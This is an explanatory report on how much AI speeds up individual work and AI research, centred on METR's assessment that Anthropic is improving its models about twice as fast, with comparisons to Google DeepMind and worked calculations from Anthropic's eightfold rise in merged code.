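Developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but programmers in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot underestimated it. They were hired through Upwork and wrote a simple web server in 56% less time with the tool. They thought they had saved only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Their task was a small, self-contained exercise, whereas METR's developers did real work in old and complicated projects.

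Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said that it made them three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People take on some low-value tasks only because AI has made them quick, and these tasks raise the speed figure much more than the value figure.

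Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around the same time, developers in METR's trial were taking 19% longer with AI. The comparison is rough because the groups are different and value isn't the same as time. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates in the survey.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. The survey sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

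METR still sees a use for surveys, which are cheap and can cover people and tools that no trial has reached. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and preferably surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves.

### From one task to a day's work to a firm

Estimates of AI's speedup on single tasks are much higher in records of real use than in the trials. METR (2026) studied 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, and METR compared that with the time the staff member spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. The person with the largest speedup also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average.

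METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on each person's overall gain. The model tended to overestimate how long tasks would take by hand, and staff used Claude Code only where they expected it to help. They also did things they would otherwise have skipped. Without Claude Code, one staff member would have skipped almost half the work in a sample of eight pull requests, measured by the time it would have taken by hand. In Anthropic's own staff survey, the share was 27%.

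The gain shrinks again over a whole day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the previous speed, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. That day's work would have taken 2.5 times as long without AI. But if coding also took half the day before AI, the researcher would get through that original mix of tasks only 1.6 times as fast.

People may not get the saved hours back, either. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley followed a technology company with 200 employees for eight months, Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*. Employees used AI to take on more tasks, including some they would once have passed to others, and worked as much as before or more. Engineers spent extra time correcting their colleagues' AI-written code, which offset part of the time those colleagues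 had saved.

A trial that measures only the person using the AI misses that loss. Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams, found in 2026 that individual gains had persisted among 22,000 developers. But review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). These data come from ordinary work without a control group, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. But they fit the finding by Demirer and colleagues that AI raised programmers' commits far more than their releases.

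Trials on whole firms are rare, and their results differ widely. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser. The experiment found no statistically significant average effect on their revenues or profits.

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of the firms received access to advanced models and technical training, and a random group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, that group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, was 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times the revenue.

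Since both groups had the same tools, the difference came from knowing where to use them. Startups' revenues vary widely, so the 1.9 revenue figure is probably much less certain than the 12%. Still, the result suggests that a firm can gain more than its workers' time savings if it uses AI on whatever was limiting its sales. A large company that only gives everyone a coding assistant should expect a much smaller gain.

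## How far AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research, so if AI can make a whole organisation faster, the effect should appear early there. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

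Acceleration here means a laboratory's current rate of progress divided by its earlier rate. It applies to the whole laboratory, whereas the speed-up (u) applies to a single task and the uplift (U) to a single worker.

### What METR could examine

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report on the company's research and development (R&D). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power (compute) used in training, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic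 supplied free tokens for the work.

The unreleased models matter because outsiders can date a model only by its launch, while METR could date unreleased ones by the day most employees got access to them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive.

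### From an index to an acceleration

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. A model therefore doesn't need to have taken every benchmark, and the index can keep rising after models have mastered the older ones. Epoch sets the scale by fixing reference models at chosen scores, such as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024.

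Capability scores have risen along roughly straight lines, so a laboratory's rate of progress is the slope of its line in points per year. To measure acceleration, METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the earlier slope. Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. A slope 1.9 times as steep would be about 26 points a year.

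Naam's rule of thumb, based on the models METR tested, is that a gain of about five points on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for AECI, a gain of 13.6 points a year would mean that the time horizon grows nearly sevenfold each year. Roughly doubling that rate, to 26 points, would mean 36-fold growth each year.

The table gives METR's estimates.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
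|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider spread comes mostly from assumptions about how benchmark difficulty is distributed. If the gap between a hard benchmark and a very hard one is larger than the main analysis assumes, recent models have gained more points than it estimates, and if the gap is smaller, they have gained fewer. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether the acceleration was small or a near-tripling.

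The 1.4 is the most important of the lower figures. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons why it is lower than Anthropic's 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam suggests instead that Anthropic was behind and caught up. A company catching up with the leaders must improve faster than they do for a while, even if the leaders never speed up. The 1.4 is therefore probably a better guide to AI progress in general, since the 1.9 describes only Anthropic.

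### A single leap or a lasting change

Most of the publicly visible acceleration came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, which is roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above that line. Mythos Preview was reportedly a larger kind of model than the Opus series, so its lead could have been a one-time gain from size. A trend line fitted through such a jump would be steeper than the old one even if progress then returned to its old pace.

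METR's data on unreleased models weaken this explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos. Anthropic's published estimate with a recent Haiku model was about 1.7, and including the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. METR also thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a single leap. It is hard to explain continued growth over several generations by one increase in size, though only a few months of scores show that growth.

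### Why METR ruled out training compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI companies were already using much more compute for each new generation of models before October 2025, so the old slope includes the effect of that growth. Compute could explain a steeper slope only if it had started to grow faster. METR had Anthropic's own figures for training compute, which outsiders have to estimate.

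Other kinds of spending could still have caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Besides training runs, spending pays for new staff, data and the computers that run experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. METR's finding about training runs and the economists' finding about total inputs could therefore both be right.

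### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considered this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. It based the estimate partly on ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

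One researcher interviewed said that coding an experiment used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, although fully autonomous work seemed likely to matter more soon. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of it are among the material Anthropic removed from the report. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full report.

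If 80% is the share of the extra progress that came from AI, AI's effect is smaller than the headline figure. AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 that Anthropic gained over its old rate, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3. Even the lowest is a substantial effect for a tool that mostly assists people, but it is far below what users believe the tool does for them.

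### Why the twelvefold gains count for little

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They voted with emoji reactions. According to The Indian Express, the figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research, including its early-2025 trial with developers, had also shown that people judge gains from AI badly.

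Personal productivity also differs from a company's progress, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and some of the extra experiments are worth little. Similar problems apply to Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code.

Cotra nevertheless argues that an acceleration of 2 requires a large gain for researchers. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from better methods. If better methods used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

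Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. Output then grows with the square root of researchers' work, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work from the same people. Improvements also get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, so she raises the requirement to about ten times as much work, close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

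The match is weaker evidence than it looks. With METR's 80% share for AI and the same assumptions, AI would need to multiply researchers' work by about four to six, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That multiple would be lower if researchers' work had more weight, and higher if progress depended more on experiments. Cotra says the multiple could plausibly be substantially more or less than ten. But her argument shows why an uplift of only 1.5 or 2 for each researcher probably could not have doubled Anthropic's progress.

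The claimed twelvefold uplift, in this sense, would be worth as much as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, 12 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the same reason for doubting an earlier report of a fourfold gain. By its test, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. According to the essay, a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

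### Bottlenecks to further acceleration

METR looked for limits that might stop the pace from rising over the next 12 months and found no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

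Finding no bottleneck in 11 weeks is modest evidence that there is none, since bottlenecks often appear only after AI has sped up the work around them. It does weigh against a common argument that a shortage of compute for experiments would already have prevented AI from speeding up research. Whether the acceleration can compound depends on further assumptions about the returns to research.

### What Anthropic redacted and why

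Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to tell readers where a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also said that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

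Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given that OpenAI has published detailed records of its agents' success on research tasks. Companies have some reason to redact methods that speed up research, because those methods would be valuable to competitors. But competitors would learn little about how to build a better model from success rates by length of task, like those OpenAI published.

Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR's team also disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project settled on an acceleration of about 2x. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

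Some of the METR team's views changed during the work. According to Mowshowitz, the researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes their result more believable than if it had confirmed what they already thought, but readers still can't check it.

### A slow starting period

An acceleration of 2 can result from fast recent growth or slow earlier growth. METR lists several reasons it could be overestimating the acceleration, including the possibility that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. Reports from within the field give this some support, since Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

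Changing the starting period can greatly change the estimated acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year, and the old rate was 13.6 only because of a slow period, the new rate of 26 would be about 1.4 times as fast as normal, the same ratio METR got with other developers' models.

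Combined revenue can similarly accelerate even if each company grows at a steady rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, without any change in either company's own rate.

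### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI fitted straight lines and various curves to four measures to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. Three of the measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's 50% time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

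Epoch could not determine the exact rate because several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well. But the finding offers a serious alternative to METR's explanation. It suggests that a change in how companies train models can greatly speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

The size of the change is about right, too. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o (May 2024) at 128.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash (early February 2025) at 135.8, a gain of about 9.5 points a year. Each was the best non-reasoning model when it came out. Two to three times that rate is 19 to 29 points a year, and Anthropic's recent rate, by the rough calculation above, is about 26. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the match is only approximate.

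The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, in the middle of METR's earlier period and eight months before the acceleration began. The switch could still have produced an apparent acceleration, because the earlier average would include months on the old, slower trend. Suppose Anthropic spent 12 months of that period on the old trend and eight on one 2.5 times as steep. Its average rate would be 1.6 times the old trend, so staying on the steeper trend afterwards would look like an acceleration of about 1.6, although nothing had changed since early 2025. The one-time jump would raise the earlier average and reduce the apparent acceleration.

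Reasoning models could therefore explain much of a measured 1.9, but probably not all of it, and they can't explain why the estimate rose when METR added the newest models. They also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. Other companies, led by OpenAI, started training reasoning models earlier, so more of their speed-up fell into the earlier period.

### Checkable tasks

AECI measures performance on tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to such well-specified tasks. Companies also train models on tasks of this kind, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell success from failure. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on checkable work and much more slowly on other work.

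Epoch AI's hand-graded tests, METR's November update to its time horizons and OpenAI's records of real research tasks all support this concern.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AI may soon take over more of the research. METR also found that gains on AECI sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice. This finding is the best reply to the concern about checkable tasks, although most of METR's evidence for it is not public.

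### Anthropic's risk report and its own threshold

Anthropic had published its own estimate before METR finished. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had accelerated its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in that version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

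In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In its review of the February report, METR had also agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons, because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

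A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

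In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

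Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than these statements suggest, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. METR also measured against Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest rate the company sustained before AI mattered. If that rate was higher than the average, an acceleration of 1.9 on METR's measure would be smaller on Anthropic's, and so short of 2. The policy also refers to overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks.

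### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an internal capability index. In October 2026 it reported that the index had risen steadily and that it saw no significant speed-up of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

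AI wrote 75% of new code across Google earlier in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers then reviewed the code. In DeepMind's October report, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

These numbers show that AI's share of the code can be far from its share of the work. If the other 12% of changes took no human time, and every change had taken equally long before AI, developers would get through their old work only about 1.14 times as fast. AI also speeds up the changes that people steer, so the real gain is larger, but the figures don't show by how much. One would expect a steady rise in the capability index if that gain is still modest.

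Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview a few weeks later, in late November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been describing a real change since the October data, or using a looser standard, since AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress. His remark deserves less weight than a careful measurement with a stated result.

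The gap between the two laboratories could have several causes. Anthropic's staff may rely more on agents than Google's do, and they may have better ones. Some Google DeepMind employees have permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder, which suggests that they see an advantage in it. Google also has a very large supply of compute, and if its progress depends more on compute, making researchers faster adds less. The two indices may also measure different things, and only Anthropic allowed an outside group to study its data, so the results are hard to compare directly. Both indicate, however, that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the rate of progress.

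### Choosing which experiments to run

Whether AI can do more than write code for researchers depends partly on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Compute for experiments is limited, so someone who chooses better experiments gets more from the same computers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight open-ended AI research tasks to measure how well people and models choose experiments and interpret them. The same coding agent programs and runs the experiments for every person and model, so differences in performance come from these two skills. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

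Claude Opus 5.5 got as far as the best recruited experts with about 43% of the experimental compute, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held through the year, AI matched the efficiency of those experts around the end of June 2026.

Under Cotra's assumption that compute and researchers' work matter equally, using compute 2.3 times as effectively would speed up the search for better methods by a factor of about 1.5. That would be a large gain, but the evidence is weak support for applying it to a laboratory. The study had only eight tasks, each had a measurable goal, and Anthropic's own researchers may choose better experiments than the people Jaffe and Sherburn could recruit. A laboratory also has to decide which goals to pursue, whereas the goals of these tasks were set in advance.

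Models do much worse when the standard is experienced researchers' opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The researchers who scored the proposals discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test kept only pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

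The two tests probably give different results because they define success differently. In TasteVal, a model can see from experimental results whether its choice worked, then choose again. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, and its judgment is checked only against other people's opinions. Much of the work of running a laboratory resembles TASTE, since nobody can run every project to find out which was worth the money. So people still decide what to work on, while AI takes over more of the search for the best way to do it.

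## From eight times as much code to more research: a worked calculation

METR used the scores of Anthropic's models to estimate that the company's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast. Another way to estimate the speedup is to look at the work of its staff. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. A month later, Kwa calculated what this would mean for research.

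Code per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so Kwa uses that period as the baseline. Code per person reached 2.5 times that baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity better than quality.

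### Total code and the time spent on it

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes at first that AI speeds up only the coding. Before AI, coding takes half of a researcher's time (f = 0.5), roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked.

The uplift formula needs u, the speed-up on coding, but Anthropic has published only the change in total code, M. The two differ because people change how long they spend coding:

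M = u × (coding time now / coding time before)

If coding becomes ten times faster and people spend half as long on it, they write five times as much code. For researchers who divide their day in the most valuable way, the ratio of coding times is (u/U)^(σ−1), which gives

M = u^σ · U^(1−σ)

Since u is larger than U, coding time falls when σ is below 1 and rises when σ is above 1. Given σ, this equation and the uplift formula determine both u and U.

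At σ = 1, the time spent coding doesn't change, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times as fast. The uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

At σ = 0.5, the equation becomes 8 = √(u·U), and the uplift formula gives √U = 2√u/(√u + 1). Substituting the second into the first, with x for √u, gives 2x²/(x + 1) = 8, or x² = 4x + 4. The positive solution is x = 2 + √8, about 4.83, so u is about 23.3 and U is 64/23.3, or about 2.75. A researcher who used to code for four hours of an eight-hour day now codes for about 82 minutes and spends the rest of the day on other work.

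If coding and other research work are strict complements (σ = 0), total code can't rise eightfold in this example. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have eight hours for other work instead of four, so they could do twice as much of it and use twice as much code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least 87.5% of their time before AI.

The table gives Kwa's results for other values of σ.

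| σ | Speed-up on coding, u | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

### What the code figure implies about σ

The uplift hardly changes across the table because a high σ goes with a low u. If coding were both very fast and a good substitute for other work, researchers would have written far more than eight times as much code. Knowing only the speed-up u would leave the uplift much less certain, since a speed-up of 8 gives an uplift of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers total code to the speed-up as a measure.

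This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly cancels when M is close to e² (about 7.4). If M were 4, the uplift would still vary little, from 2.1 at σ = 0.5 to 1.9 at σ = 2.

Kwa also uses the figure to rule out low values of σ. Researchers at Anthropic probably spend more than 17% of their time coding and code less than 23 times as fast as before, so σ should be at least 0.5. This conflicts with the lower estimates for production in general. If σ were 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, researchers would code for only 17 minutes a day. If it were 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimate between AI's output and later human effort, they would code about 270 times as fast as before and spend seven minutes a day coding.

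Kwa's conclusion depends on researchers having spent their time well. If σ is 0.3, sensible researchers would not have written so much code, and a good part of it must be worth less than the formula assumes. Demirer and colleagues found a large gap between extra commits and extra releases, which makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

### From the researcher to the laboratory

For the effect on a whole laboratory, which also depends on computing power for experiments, Kwa borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

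research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Labour is how many times faster everyone works, and compute is the multiple of computing power available for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If compute stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace of research with the same compute takes an uplift of about 3.5 (2^(1/0.55)).

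Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and also finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. A thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* can help in choosing between these values. In it, a company has the same total compute but fewer researchers and less time, and the reader estimates how much progress it would make. If everyone at a laboratory worked at a tenth of the normal speed, research would continue at 28% of its normal pace with a labour exponent of 0.55, and at half with 0.3. Someone who thinks half is too high should choose a labour exponent above 0.3.

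Kwa leaves out a step in Greenblatt's calculation. The rule covers research into better methods, which Greenblatt estimates supplies about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. An uplift of 2.83 therefore raises the overall pace to 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times. To double the overall pace, research must go 2.5 times as fast, as in Cotra's calculation, which requires an uplift of about 5.3.

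| Exponent on labour | Research pace at U = 2.83 | Overall AI progress at U = 2.83 | Uplift that doubles research | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Kwa says that Anthropic would reach its safety threshold, a doubling caused by AI, at an uplift of about 3.5. But the threshold refers to overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison. The uncertainty about the exponent matters more than this correction.

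Compute is growing too, and Kwa estimates that it triples every year. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling. The 5.1 figure overstates the acceleration because the earlier pace also relied on fast-growing compute and because new ideas get harder to find.

### How much of the new code counts

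The calculation above treats a new line of code as equal to an old one, but AI often writes longer code for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, the central estimate, its real output rose 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1.

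Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when the total was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa's impression is that later models don't write much wordier code. If the whole 2.5-fold rise were padding, the growth since then would still be 3.2-fold, and the uplift about 1.8.

AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models a case in which the two kinds of code took equal time to write before AI, and AI made writing the unimportant code 22.6 times faster and the important code 2.8 times faster. About three-quarters of the lines would then be unimportant, but the uplift would still be 2.49. Other plausible proportions give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

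The extra code might be worth even less than that model allows. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. If AI lets someone build a tool 25 times faster, it makes sense to build it even if it's worth only 4% as much as ordinary work that would have taken as long by hand. But work that nobody would have done by hand can be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

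People may also code more because it's easy or enjoyable. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and σ is 1. The best plan is to keep coding for four hours a day, which gives an uplift of 2.2. A researcher who likes directing agents and does it for 6.4 hours produces eight times as much code but has only 1.6 hours left for other work. The true uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.8, but calculating it from M gives 2.83. Records of how researchers divide their time would help show how common this is, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

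The average can also mislead. The eightfold figure is total code divided by the number of people who contributed code in the past year. If half of them wrote 15 times as much as before and the other half wrote the same amount, the average would be eight, but the average uplift would be 2.4. Kwa also considers whether occasional contributors have dropped out of the count, which would raise the figure, but thinks this is unlikely.

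The most important assumption may be f, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. With σ = 1 and M = 8, the uplift is 2 if f is one-third and 4 if f is two-thirds. The next table combines different values of f with smaller values of M, all at σ = 1. Its last column applies Greenblatt's rule for research to the case f = 0.5.

| What counts as real code | M | U if f = 1/3 | U if f = 1/2 | U if f = 2/3 | Research pace if f = 1/2 |
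|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line | 8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Code is 1.22 times as long | 6.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Code is 2.57 times as long | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Wordier code, much of it of little value | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

At f = 0.5, the uplift falls below 2 only if more than half of the new code is padding or worthless, so that real output has risen less than fourfold. The estimate could also be too low, because AI may speed up other work. If it made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift with every line counted would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

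### The disagreement at METR

The bottom row of the table shows the view of Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the calculation. Kwa published those comments with it. Rush guesses that AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and that something like half of it has very little value, which leaves about 2.5 times as much real code. Rush says the argument "falls apart" on those numbers. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about who is included in the average.

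Rush still finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible, but objects to how much Kwa concludes from one measure when no single measure can currently show what is going on. The two could settle much of their disagreement with data Anthropic already has. For example, researchers could ask a model to shorten old and new code as much as possible without breaking it, then compare how much it removes from each.

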